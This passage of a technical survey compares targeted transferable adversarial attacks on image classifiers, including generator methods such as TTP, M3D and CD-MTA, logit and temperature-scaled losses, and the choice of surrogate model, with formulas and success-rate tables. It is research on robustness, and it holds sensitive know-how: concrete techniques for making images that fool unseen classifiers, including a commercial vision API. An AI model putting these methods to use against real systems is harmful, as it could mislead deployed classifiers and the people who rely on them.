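The generator also gets a great deal of optimisation. TTP trains for 20 passes over 50,000 pictures and their copies, or about two million gradient computations per target class. A ten-step iterative attack uses ten per picture. Naseer and colleagues ran the iterative attacks at default settings, while the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* gives targeted attacks 300 steps. Naseer and colleagues also left out the logit attack, which Zhao and colleagues found to transfer better than cross-entropy.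 The gap between generators and iterative attacks is therefore an upper estimate.

TTP still outperformed the other generators when tested on 100 target classes. 77.48% of its attacks from ResNet-50 succeeded on DenseNet-121, compared with 60.34% for CDA and 58.10% for GAP.

Training a generator on four DenseNets instead of one raised its success rate on ResNet-152 from 57.11% to 83.48%. The generated patterns suggest that this helped because networks can learn to recognise the same class by different features, even when they belong to the same family and were trained on the same pictures. When the target class was "snowmobile", a generator trained on DenseNet-121 mostly drew the vehicle's blades, while one trained on DenseNet-169 drew the pine trees behind it. This fits poorly with the view that features are what models share.

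### Where the lead over CDA comes from

Naseer and colleagues tested TTP's parts separately by transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to a VGG16 trained on stylised ImageNet. The images in that dataset have the textures of paintings, so a network trained on them has to rely more on shape and is much harder to attack. Training with the first loss alone gave more than twice the success rate of GAP or CDA. Adding the blur raised the rate further, adding the altered copies raised it a lot, and adding the similarity loss raised it slightly. The complete TTP beat both GAP and CDA after one pass over the training images, although they had been trained for twenty.

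The new objective clearly matters in this test, but it may matter less against ordinary targets. TTP from ResNet-50 reached the target class on an ordinary VGG16 63.5% of the time without the altered copies and 78.8% with them. On VGG19, a very similar network, CDA reached 64.58% and the complete TTP 78.15%. These figures come from two different target models, but they suggest that most of TTP's lead over CDA on ordinary networks comes from the altered copies, which an attacker could add to a generator trained on cross-entropy. The near tie between TTP and the cross-entropy generator that Zhao, Chu and colleagues trained on one fixed ResNet-50 supports the same conclusion.

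The benefit of the copies also varied greatly by class. On VGG16, success rose from 43.9% to 94.9% for "hippopotamus" but stayed at about 57% for "grey owl". An average over ten classes can therefore depend heavily on which ten the researchers pick.

### A source model without classes

The most direct test of whether an attack needs class boundaries uses MoCo, the network that learned its features from unlabelled pictures. TTP can use MoCo as a source model because its losses only compare outputs, whereas GAP and CDA need a class score to optimise. TTP applies softmax to MoCo's features as if each one were a class. Naseer and colleagues report that this version reached the target class more often than GAP and CDA did with source models trained on labelled pictures.

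Targeted transfer thus doesn't require a class boundary, since a generator can steer pictures into a chosen class of an unseen classifier without using one. The result is weaker evidence that boundaries harm transfer, because the MoCo version differs from GAP and CDA in its source model, loss, blur and altered copies all at once.

A cleaner experiment would keep MoCo's features fixed and train a single classification layer on them with labelled pictures. The attacker could then run the same generator once on the features and once on the new layer's class scores, with the same blur and copies. Any difference in transfer would come from the last layer, where the class boundaries are. If the attack on the features transferred clearly better, that would be good evidence for Naseer and colleagues' argument.

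### Adversarially trained targets

At ε = 16, TTP mostly fails against networks with even light adversarial training. With ResNet-50 as the source, it reached the target class 4.63% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of half a pixel level, and 0.56% of the time on one trained to resist changes of a full level. The second network lost only about four points of accuracy on clean pictures. Training the generator on four ResNets raised the two rates to 14.23% and 1.24%. Doubling ε to 32 with the same four ResNets raised them further, to 70.22% and 34.21%, but made the changes easier to see.

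*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* found a related pattern with untargeted attacks. As the generator trained, transfer to an ordinary network rose, while transfer to an adversarially trained version of the same network fell. For a generator trained on paintings with Inception-v3 as the source model, blurring the output lowered success on the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 from 99.8% to 97.6% but raised it on the adversarially trained version from 64.8% to 75.9%. The paper concludes that the two kinds of network rely on different features. If so, a generator trained on an ordinary source model will learn the features that ordinary networks share, whether it is trained using class scores or by matching outputs.

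### One generator for many classes

A TTP generator serves only one target class, so covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 1,000 generators. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) describes several designs that instead give the generator a second input specifying the class. OnceMAN and C-GSP use the class label, which works for a limited number of classes per generator. CGNC uses a vector that an image-text model produces from a description of the class, such as "a photo of a fire truck".

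GAKer, introduced in *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), takes a picture of the target class as input instead. Its loss uses no class labels. It penalizes the cosine distance between the target picture's features and those of the perturbed picture, and between the target picture's features and those of the perturbation alone. The generator is meant to imitate any picture it receives, including pictures of classes absent from its training.

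### The data-leakage objection

Researchers have called some of these attacks "cross-domain" because the generator can learn from paintings or comics and then perturb photographs. With ResNet-50 as the source model, TTP trained on paintings made DenseNet-121 predict the target class 84.76% of the time, slightly more often than when it trained on ImageNet pictures. Gonçalves and colleagues object that the training still relies on ImageNet, the dataset that is supposed to be unknown. Both the source and target models learned from ImageNet, and TTP's 1,300 pictures of the target class come from its training set. They call this data leakage, since the owner of a private model would keep that data secret.

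The objection rightly limits what "cross-domain" means, but it doesn't affect comparisons between TTP, GAP and CDA on ImageNet. All three used the same source models there, although only TTP had pictures of the target class. CDA has also passed a stricter test, but only for untargeted attacks. A generator trained on comics, with a source model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, changed VGG19's label on 67.75% of ImageNet pictures at ε = 16, compared with 33.80% for random noise.

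To avoid the leakage, Gonçalves and colleagues built CD-MTA. Its generator receives the picture to perturb and one picture $x_t$ of the target class, and merges the features of the two while keeping track of where in the image each feature occurs. The main loss compares the source model's activations at a middle layer $l$:

$$1 - \frac{F_l(x')\cdot F_l(x_t)}{\|F_l(x')\|\,\|F_l(x_t)\|}$$

A smaller second loss trains the generator to produce perturbed pictures from which its own encoder extracts the target picture's features. Adding this loss raised the success rate of attacks from ResNet-50 to DeiT, a vision transformer, from 7.89% to 15.09%, but made little difference on most other target models.

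They trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800 and on classifiers for different datasets. The table gives targeted success rates (%) with ResNet-50 as the source model and ε = 16.

| Target model and classes | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, 800 new ImageNet classes | 2.09 | 23.80 | 34.64 |
| ViT, 800 new ImageNet classes | 0.34 | 1.44 | 8.87 |
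| SENet-154, aircraft | 1.74 | 0.69 | 21.11 |
| SENet-154, cars | 0.58 | 0.26 | 17.12 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.54 | 1.14 | 9.07 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 9.86 | 3.60 | 11.76 |
| STL-10 classifier | 10.24 | 3.90 | 6.69 |
| SVHN classifier (house numbers) | 9.87 | 2.00 | 19.26 |

The last three datasets have ten classes each, so an attack that sent every picture to the same class, regardless of the requested target, would score 10%. CGNC's scores there are close to that. CD-MTA does only slightly better on CIFAR-10 and worse on STL-10. Its results on aircraft, cars and birds are more impressive, because those datasets have many more classes.

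The objection also partly applies to the ImageNet rows. CD-MTA's generator wasn't trained on the 800 classes, but its source model was trained on all 1,000, and that training shaped the middle layer used to compute the loss. This may partly explain why CD-MTA does better on DenseNet-121 than on the bird or car classifiers.

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether generators favor the classes they were trained on. They targeted only the 800 new classes and measured the share of the resulting errors that fell in the 200 training classes. This share was about 20% for random noise, as expected for 200 of 1,000 classes, about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, and close to the random-noise level for CD-MTA.

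The CD-MTA paper compares the same generator trained on each block of ResNet-50 and on its logits, which bears directly on the role of class boundaries. On the 800 new classes, the middle layers with 14×14 feature maps worked best, and the deepest layers and the logits worked worse. Those middle layers form the network's third stage, where FDA and ILAP also transferred best. This is a fairer comparison of features with class scores than most, because the attack design stays the same. But it still puts logits at a disadvantage, because CD-MTA needs information about where things are in the picture to align the two images, and logits contain none. The target classes were also new to the generator, so the result may not hold for classes it has trained on.

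*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses a generative model differently. It searches the latent space of a model that already produces realistic images, the compact codes from which the model builds them, instead of changing pixels directly. The paper argues that this restricts the attack to more structured changes, which transfer better between architectures. The method therefore changes which perturbations the attack can produce, whereas TTP changes the objective computed with the source model. The latent search still needs an objective, which could be a class score or a match between features.

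## Class-score attacks with better losses and enough iterations

Most of the iterative attacks that performed worse than FDA and TTP used cross-entropy and ran for ten or twenty steps. If they hadn't converged, or if cross-entropy is a poor loss for targeted attacks, their failure is weak evidence against class scores in general. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving the ordinary attack more steps and the logit loss, and it roughly matched TTP without a trained generator.

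### Why cross-entropy stalls

For a target class $t$, the cross-entropy is $J = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the logit loss is $-z_t$. Their gradients with respect to the target logit are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial(-z_t)}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

Once the source model assigns 99% probability to "fire truck", the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to −0.01, while the gradient of the logit loss is still −1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy attack stops improving because its gradient vanishes.

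That can't be the whole explanation. I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying the whole gradient by a small positive number leaves the step unchanged, apart from rounding errors. The two losses also differ in direction. In terms of the last features $h$ and the class weights $W_i$, the cross-entropy attack pushes along

$$-\frac{1}{1-p_t}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = W_t - \sum_{i\neq t}\frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\,W_i$$

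The fractions sum to one, and the strongest competitor gets the largest one. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the picture away from whichever class the source model ranks second, and that class may not be a serious competitor on the target model. The logit loss, by contrast, pushes only along $W_t$.

The Carlini–Wagner loss helps separate the two explanations. It raises the target logit relative to the highest other logit, and without its optional cap its gradient doesn't fade. Zhao and colleagues still found the logit loss consistently much better, with or without the cap. They suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and can interfere with raising the target logit. Cross-entropy may therefore do poorly partly because it follows the source model's nearest boundaries, much as Naseer and colleagues argued, but using a different class score is enough to avoid that problem.

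### From twenty steps to three hundred

Zhao and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with an assigned target class, at ε = 16. Every attack used momentum and random image transformations. The table gives targeted success rates (%) after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Source and target model | Cross-entropy: 20 / 100 / 300 | Logit loss: 20 / 100 / 300 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
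| ResNet-50 to VGG16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |

When attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss at 20 steps adds 2.4 points, running cross-entropy for 300 steps adds 15.7, and doing both adds 45.6. A study that stopped at 20 steps would have missed nearly all of the logit loss's advantage. Untargeted attacks converge much faster, which may be why researchers thought short runs were also enough for targeted ones.

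Using too few iterations can also reverse the ranking of two losses. Against targets that resembled some of the source models in an ensemble, Po+Trip averaged 56.8% and cross-entropy 51.6% after 20 steps. After 100 steps, Po+Trip averaged 84.4% and cross-entropy 87.7%.

The success rate also depends on the target class. When the target was the class the model ranked second for the clean picture, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. For the class ranked last, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. Weng and colleagues repeated this test and got nearly the same results for the logit loss, but cross-entropy succeeded only 77.4% of the time for the second-ranked class and 7.0% for the last. The logit loss's advantage on unlikely classes therefore looks reliable, but cross-entropy's lead on the second-ranked class may not be.

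All these networks were trained on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, whose training data and labels they didn't know. They counted an attack as successful if the target class, or one close in meaning, appeared anywhere in the returned list of labels. The logit loss succeeded on 18 images and cross-entropy on 7, although each removed the correct label from the list for 51 images.

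### Momentum and random transformations

These attacks combine three older techniques, each of which leaves the class-score loss unchanged:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{K * \nabla_x J(T(x_i), t)}{\|K * \nabla_x J(T(x_i), t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\}$$

Momentum keeps a share $\mu$ of the earlier gradients, which steadies the direction. The filter $K$ blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the picture. $T$ randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step, a technique called input diversity.

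Zhao and colleagues found that input diversity alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or blurring alone made little difference. Combining all three worked best. The researchers think input diversity helps more than blurring because its transformation $T$ changes at every step, while the blur stays the same. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of the source model at one image size is unlikely to keep working as the size changes.

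The same techniques explain a result that had seemed to favour hidden features. In Inkawhich and colleagues' test with no limit on the change, four-layer FDA had reached 65.8% and cross-entropy 10.1%. When Zhao and colleagues ran class-score attacks with random transformations on the same pair of models, for the same number of steps, cross-entropy reached 69.3% and the logit loss 84.1%. FDA might also have gained from the transformations, but Zhao and colleagues didn't have its code, so they compared their results with the published figures.

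In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggest why transformations help. They added perturbations made for one picture to other pictures and counted how often the source model then predicted the target class. Perturbations made with all three techniques worked on more pictures than those from plain I-FGSM, and they also transfer better between models. Their attack therefore optimises one perturbation on both the whole picture and a random enlarged crop, and rewards similar hidden features in the two.

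Working across pictures doesn't guarantee transfer across models, though. Zhao and colleagues used the logit loss to make one pattern per class from a plain grey image. These patterns produced the chosen class in 65.9% of pictures on VGG16 and 22.8% on ResNet-50, even though VGG16 is a much worse source model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports that the attack by Wei and colleagues succeeds 100% of the time on its source model but transfers poorly to other architectures, and attributes the poor transfer to overfitting.

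### Flat regions of the loss

An attacker can also look for a region where the loss stays favourable when the picture changes slightly. Suppose the target model's loss around a picture resembles the source model's loss, shifted slightly. In an untargeted attack, which seeks a high loss, a picture on a narrow peak of the source model's loss would then have a much lower loss on the target model, while a picture on a broad peak would still have a high loss.

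The usual way to find such regions is to compute the gradient at several random points near the current picture and average the results. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that this finds broad but low peaks, whereas momentum alone finds high but narrow ones. Their compromise places each new sample in the direction of the previous sample's gradient:

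$$\hat{x}_i = x_t + |r_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is random noise and $g_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous sample. The distance is still random, but the samples are now biased towards higher loss.

Two other papers from 2025 question how much local flatness can achieve. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* criticises earlier methods for relying too heavily on flatness around the current point, and also tracks how the perturbation's overall direction changes. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* gives a bound linking flatness to transfer. The bound includes the largest difference between the source and target models' losses near the picture, which an attacker without the target model can't measure. Adversarial examples in a flat region of the source model's loss may therefore still transfer poorly if the two models differ enough there.

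Despite this work, *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) still defines the standard transfer attack as the same basic loop, a series of sign steps that raise the source model's loss.

### The logit attack against TTP

Zhao and colleagues compared their 300-step logit attack with TTP on the ten target classes from TTP's tests. The source model was either ResNet-50 or an ensemble of four ResNets. The table gives targeted success rates (%).

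| Budget and source | DenseNet-121: logit | DenseNet-121: TTP | VGG16: logit | VGG16: TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16, ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 | 78.6 |
| ε = 16, four ResNets | 99.4 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 |
| ε = 8, ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| ε = 8, four ResNets | 92.6 | 63.2 | 87.0 | 66.2 |

TTP wins only in the first row, the setting closest to how researchers usually report it. With four source models, the logit attack wins by 6 to 8 points at the larger budget and by 21 to 29 at the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable parts of the target class, which needs a larger budget, and that training on many images already gives it some of the benefit of an ensemble.

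The results at ε = 8 may understate how well the generators perform. Zhao and colleagues don't state which budget they used to train them, and a generator trained at ε = 16 and then clipped to 8 would be at a disadvantage.

Whether TTP or the logit attack takes less computation depends on how many pictures the attacker has. TTP needs about two million gradient computations per target class before it can attack anything, while the logit attack needs 300 per picture. By that count, TTP takes less computation after roughly 6,700 pictures with the same target class.

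### Starting from a weak source model

Results from VGG sources offer some support for distribution matching. From VGG16, the logit attack reached only 11.2% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, while TTP from VGG19 reached 45.87% and 45.77% on the same targets. Zhao and colleagues think VGG16 is a poor source because it lacks skip connections, but TTP evidently transfers better from a similar network.

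These figures come from different protocols. Naseer and colleagues used VGG19, about 50,000 validation images and ten target classes, while Zhao and colleagues used VGG16 and 1,000 images, each with its own assigned class. The ResNet-50 results give a rough idea of how much the choice of classes matters. Switching to TTP's ten classes raised the logit attack from 72.5% to 75.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 62.7% to 72.5% on VGG16. A gap of more than 30 points is therefore probably mostly real, though nobody has measured it under one protocol.

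Stronger transformations close part of the gap. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, observed that networks rely on different parts of a picture to detect the target class, so a single "fire truck" may lie in a region that has little effect on the target model's output. At each step they cut the picture into 16 blocks, place nine of them on blank backgrounds, and attack these together with the whole picture. With a VGG16 source and 200 steps, this raised the logit attack's success rate from 10.6% to 21.8% on ResNet-50 and from 12.8% to 22.3% on DenseNet-121. The extra computation from processing ten images per step instead of one is unlikely to explain the gain, since tripling the steps from 100 to 300 had added less than three points.

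A transformation that displays the image on the surface of random 3D objects does even better. Weng and colleagues report that, with VGG16 as the source, the logit loss with this transformation had an average success rate of 37.7% over nine target models, including two adversarially trained models on which it never succeeded. A weak source model is therefore a serious problem for the plain logit attack, but a much smaller one for class-score attacks in general.

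TTP also keeps an advantage over the logit attack when the target is very different from the source. With ResNet-50 as the source, Zeng and colleagues found that the logit attack with local blocks beat TTP on DenseNet-121 (83.1% against 79.5%) but did worse on Inception-v3 (22.8% against 39.8%) and on Swin, a vision transformer (35.8% against 44.6%). Adding their blocks to another iterative attack, which mixes features of other images into the source model's hidden layers as noise, beat TTP on both, with 59.0% on Inception-v3 and 59.3% on Swin.

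### Keeping the logit margin growing

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy and divided every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. If "fire truck" leads its only competitor by 10, the competitor's probability is about 0.005%. With $T = 5$ the lead counts as 2 and the competitor gets 12%, so the attack continues to widen the margin. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with 300 steps, the success rates were:

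| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 (plain cross-entropy) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 19.5 | 42.7 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

The last two columns agree for a reason. At a very high temperature, all 1,000 probabilities are close to 1/1,000. If the class weights roughly cancel when summed, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J_T}{\partial h} \approx -\frac{W_t}{T}$$

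This points the same way as the logit loss's gradient, $-W_t$, and the sign step ignores the factor $1/T$. The logit loss is therefore the extreme case in which the attack stops comparing classes. The best results lie between the extremes, where the attack still compares the target class with others without one or two competitors dominating. On this pair of models, some information about the source model's boundaries helps.

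The best temperature depends on the rest of the attack. From VGG16 to DenseNet-121, $T = 5$ reached 7.8% and the logit loss 13.9%, but with the 3D transformation $T = 5$ did better from VGG16 too, averaging 41.9%. An attacker who tuned $T$ on the target would be making hidden queries. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, trace part of the problem to the spread of the logits, which differs between networks. They divide the logits by

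$$C = \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{\sigma\, T}$$

where $z_{\max}$, $\bar{z}$ and $\sigma$ are the largest logit, the mean and the standard deviation for the current picture. The scaling then adapts to each source model and picture.

Weng and colleagues also ran the fairest test of TTP's objective. They kept TTP's generator and training settings, with ResNet-50 as the source model, and replaced only the matching losses with cross-entropy. The table gives targeted success rates (%) at ε = 16, alongside the figures Naseer and colleagues published for TTP.

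| Loss used to train the generator | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.44 | 78.96 | 76.22 | 78.24 |
| TTP's matching losses | 78.15 | 81.64 | 80.56 | 78.25 |
| Cross-entropy with $T = 5$ | 86.65 | 90.55 | 90.30 | 93.22 |

On average over these four targets, matching beats plain cross-entropy by about 4 points, and cross-entropy with $T = 5$ beats matching by about 10. The version with $T = 5$ needs no pictures of the target class. GAP, the older cross-entropy generator, averaged about 64% on the same targets, so roughly 12 of TTP's 15 points over GAP come from training settings that also help cross-entropy. Gradient size matters more when training a generator than in an iterative attack, because generator training averages gradients over a batch. Under plain cross-entropy, pictures that already fool the source model contribute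 almost nothing to that average.

### Generators trained against classifiers that disagree

The error bound behind M3D, the cross-entropy generator of Zhao, Chu and colleagues, follows from a short argument. Let $e_f$ be the share of altered pictures that a model $f$ fails to put in the target class, and $d(f,g)$ the share on which two models give different labels. If the target model $b$ misses the target class on a picture, then either the source model $s$ misses it too or the two disagree. Hence

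$$e_b \;\le\; e_s + d(s,b) \;\le\; e_s + \sup_{f,g\in H} d(f,g)$$

where $H$ contains all classifiers that do the ordinary task well. The published bound adds a minor term because the attacker measures these shares on a limited sample. If the attack misses on 2% of pictures on the source model and no two good classifiers disagree on more than 30%, it misses on at most 32% on any target.

The bound is more useful for explaining the method than for guaranteeing its success. Wang and colleagues showed that perturbations can fool ResNet-50 almost every time and VGG-16 almost never, and for such images the largest disagreement between models is close to 100%. M3D also estimates this maximum from only two networks, so its estimate can be too low.

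Training alternates between the generator $G$ and the two networks, $D_1$ and $D_2$:

$$\min_G \Big[ L_a + \max_{D_1,D_2}\,(L_d - L_c) \Big]$$

$L_a$ is the cross-entropy for the target class on both networks, $L_d$ is the difference between their outputs on the altered images, and $L_c$ is their error on clean images.

With ResNet-50 as the source, one fixed network gave 81.73% on DenseNet-121, two trainable networks gave 85.07%, and adding the disagreement term raised this to 94.39%. The disagreement term therefore accounts for most of the gain. Setting $T = 5$ with one fixed source model is a much simpler change and already gave 90.55%.

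M3D's advantage is clearest with the weak source, VGG19, from which it reached 79.46% on DenseNet-121 and 81.91% on ResNet-50, over 33 points more than TTP under the same protocol. Zhao, Chu and colleagues start from the same observation as Naseer and colleagues, that models differ. But they keep the class score and move the source models' boundaries during training, so the generator can't rely on where any one boundary lies.

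Adversarially trained targets remain hard to attack. On the two lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50s that TTP mostly failed to fool, M3D did only slightly better, with success rates of 7.82% and 0.85%.

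## Choosing and training the source model

M3D keeps the class-score objective and retrains its source models during the attack. An attacker can also leave the attack unchanged and start with a better source model. If a better source model improves transfer as much as a feature-level or distribution-matching objective does, the class-score objective was probably not the main limit on how well older attacks transferred.

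### Stopping the training early

The change that takes the least compute is to train the source model for less time. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 passes over the data and saved a copy after each. They call a copy undertrained if it comes before the one with the lowest validation loss. They attacked the saved copies with a budget of about 13 levels and tested the resulting adversarial examples on separately trained networks.

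In attacks between two ResNet18 networks, copies of the source model from roughly the 20th to the 40th training pass transferred best to targets at almost every stage of training, not just to targets at a similar stage.

The table shows the target's remaining accuracy (%) after an untargeted attack with ResNet18 as the source model, so lower is better for the attacker. The intermediate-level attack is Huang and colleagues' feature-level method, guided by I-FGSM.

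| Target model | I-FGSM, fully trained source | Intermediate-level, fully trained source | I-FGSM, undertrained source | Intermediate-level, undertrained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 24.43 | 11.57 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.36 | 10.24 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| GoogLeNet | 35.42 | 16.76 | 5.61 | 6.04 |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.60 | 9.42 | 2.13 | 2.44 |

The plain attack on an undertrained source beats the more sophisticated attack on a fully trained one by 7 to 11 points. Using hidden features in the attack more than halves the target's accuracy when the source is fully trained, but makes almost no difference when it is undertrained. The target has so little accuracy left to lose in the undertrained case that a small benefit may not show up in these tests.

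Gains on ImageNet were smaller. Undertraining a DenseNet-121 source cut GoogLeNet's remaining accuracy from 30.73% to 18.21%, but undertraining a MobileNetV2 source did not consistently help.

Miller and Vosoughi want a source model whose decision boundary is simple and close to the one most networks learn, rather than trying to avoid that boundary. They couldn't measure a boundary's complexity directly, so they measured how sharply the loss curves near test images. For every architecture except MobileNetV2, this curvature had a local minimum at the copy whose attacks transferred best. Momentum also helped more on source models with higher curvature (average correlation 0.86), as one would expect if momentum carries an attack past small local peaks in the loss.

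The other proposed explanation is that undertrained networks have gradients more like those of other networks. Gradient similarity jumped after the 30th pass, when the training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. But in many cases it stayed high in copies saved later in training, which transferred worse, so gradient similarity can't be the whole explanation.

An attacker must still decide when to stop training the source model. For each attack except TAP, the same saved copy worked best against every target, so the attacker could choose it by testing on their own models, without querying the target.

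### Slightly robust source models

All those attacks were untargeted. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested targeted attacks using ResNet50 source models adversarially trained at different strengths. Their robustness parameter is the maximum Euclidean length of the training perturbations. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each value by less than a tenth of an 8-bit level, while the attacks may change each value by up to 16 levels.

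They attacked 1,000 pictures from different classes, each with a randomly assigned target class. Each attack ran for 300 steps with momentum, blurring and random transformations, the combination that Zhao and colleagues recommend. The table gives targeted success rates (%) at ε = 16.

| Loss and source model | Xception | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, standard | 10.4 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
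| Logit loss, standard | 45.9 | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Cross-entropy, robustness 0.1 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 78.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Logit loss, robustness 0.1 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Cross-entropy, robustness 1 | 60.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit loss, robustness 1 | 56.1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

With the logit loss, replacing the standard ResNet50 with a slightly robust one raises the success rate against Xception from 45.9% to 77.2%. The gains are proportionally larger against the vision transformer ViT (3.9% to 33.4%) and CLIP, an image-text model that was not trained on ImageNet labels (0.4% to 11.2%). Changing the source model helps more than changing the loss. Cross-entropy on the slightly robust source has a higher success rate than the logit loss on the standard source against every target in the table.

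At a robustness of 1, cross-entropy even beats the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional targets that Springer and colleagues tested. This suggests that relying on the source model's boundaries, as cross-entropy does, may do less harm when the source model is more robust. Cross-entropy may also do better here because robust models tend to be less confident, so its gradient takes longer to fade.

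The logit loss reached 78.8% on VGG16 from the slightly robust source. Inkawhich and colleagues' strongest FDA attack reached 43.5% from an ordinary ResNet-50, but it ran for only ten steps and on different images.

Beyond a certain point, making the source model more robust reduces transfer. Transfer to convolutional targets peaked at a robustness of about 0.1, while transfer to transformers peaked at a higher value. Springer and colleagues think that a network trained to resist larger changes learns to ignore many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use. An attack on such a network gains nothing by altering those patterns, so the target's prediction may not change. In the earlier worked example, light adversarial training would reduce the weight the source model gives to its private feature $u$, but heavy training would also make it ignore part of the shared feature $s$.

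If this is right, attacks on robust targets should transfer better from more robust sources, because robust targets don't rely on the fragile patterns either. Tests on five networks with a robustness of 3 fit this prediction. Attacks from the standard source did not transfer to them, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust.

### Do the features transfer as well?

A targeted attack might succeed by altering a few vulnerable features that both models use, or by altering many features at once. To find out which, Springer and colleagues ran a feature-level attack on the last hidden layer. They chose ten target images and 990 starting images, each from a different class. They then changed each starting image, within a budget of 16 levels, so that its activations in the source model matched those of each target in turn. This gave 9,900 pairs, each made up of an altered image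 and its target.

They passed every pair through the target models and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. If the two networks used the same features, the two inputs in each pair would produce similar activations in the target too.

With a standard source, the similarity was 0.462 on Xception and 0.066 on ViT. It rose to 0.594 and 0.195 with a source robustness of 0.1, then fell to 0.404 and 0.086 with a robustness of 5. On CLIP, it rose from 0.529 to a peak of 0.613 at a robustness of 1. The source models that transfer features best are therefore close to those that transfer target classes best.

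Changes in similarity are more informative than its absolute values. CLIP's similarity was 0.529 with a standard source, although targeted attacks from that source almost never worked on it. Unrelated pictures may already have fairly similar activations in CLIP. Even the best result on ViT, 0.206, is far from a close match.

Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may not share many features, even when an attack on class scores transfers between them. This counts against the premise that features vary less between networks than decision boundaries do. However, they tested only the last hidden layer, where features are most specific to the source model, whereas FDA worked best in the third of four stages. They also used only ResNet50 as a source, so another architecture might need a different amount of robustness.

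### Smoothness against gradient similarity

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains the peak as a trade-off between two properties of the source model, the smoothness of its loss and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. Both appear in a lower bound on the probability that an untargeted attack transfers. With the other quantities collected into two numbers, $C$ and $k$, the bound has the form

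$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; C - k\sqrt{1-S}$$

Here $S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients over all pictures. The number $C$ is larger when the attack succeeds more often on the source model, both models make fewer mistakes on clean pictures, and the source model's loss is smoother.

Smoothness is about how quickly the gradient changes as the picture changes. Near a picture $x$, the loss is approximately

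$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \nabla J(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\|\delta\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If $\sigma$ is small, the gradient at the clean picture remains a good guide across the whole budget. If $\sigma$ is large, the loss can have peaks and dips that other models lack.

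The bound shows which properties matter but gives no useful guarantee for typical pairs of ImageNet models. If the attack nearly always succeeds on the source and the target's loss is fairly smooth, $k$ is about 1.4. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost perpendicular, so $S$ is near zero. The bound is then negative even if $C$ is 1.

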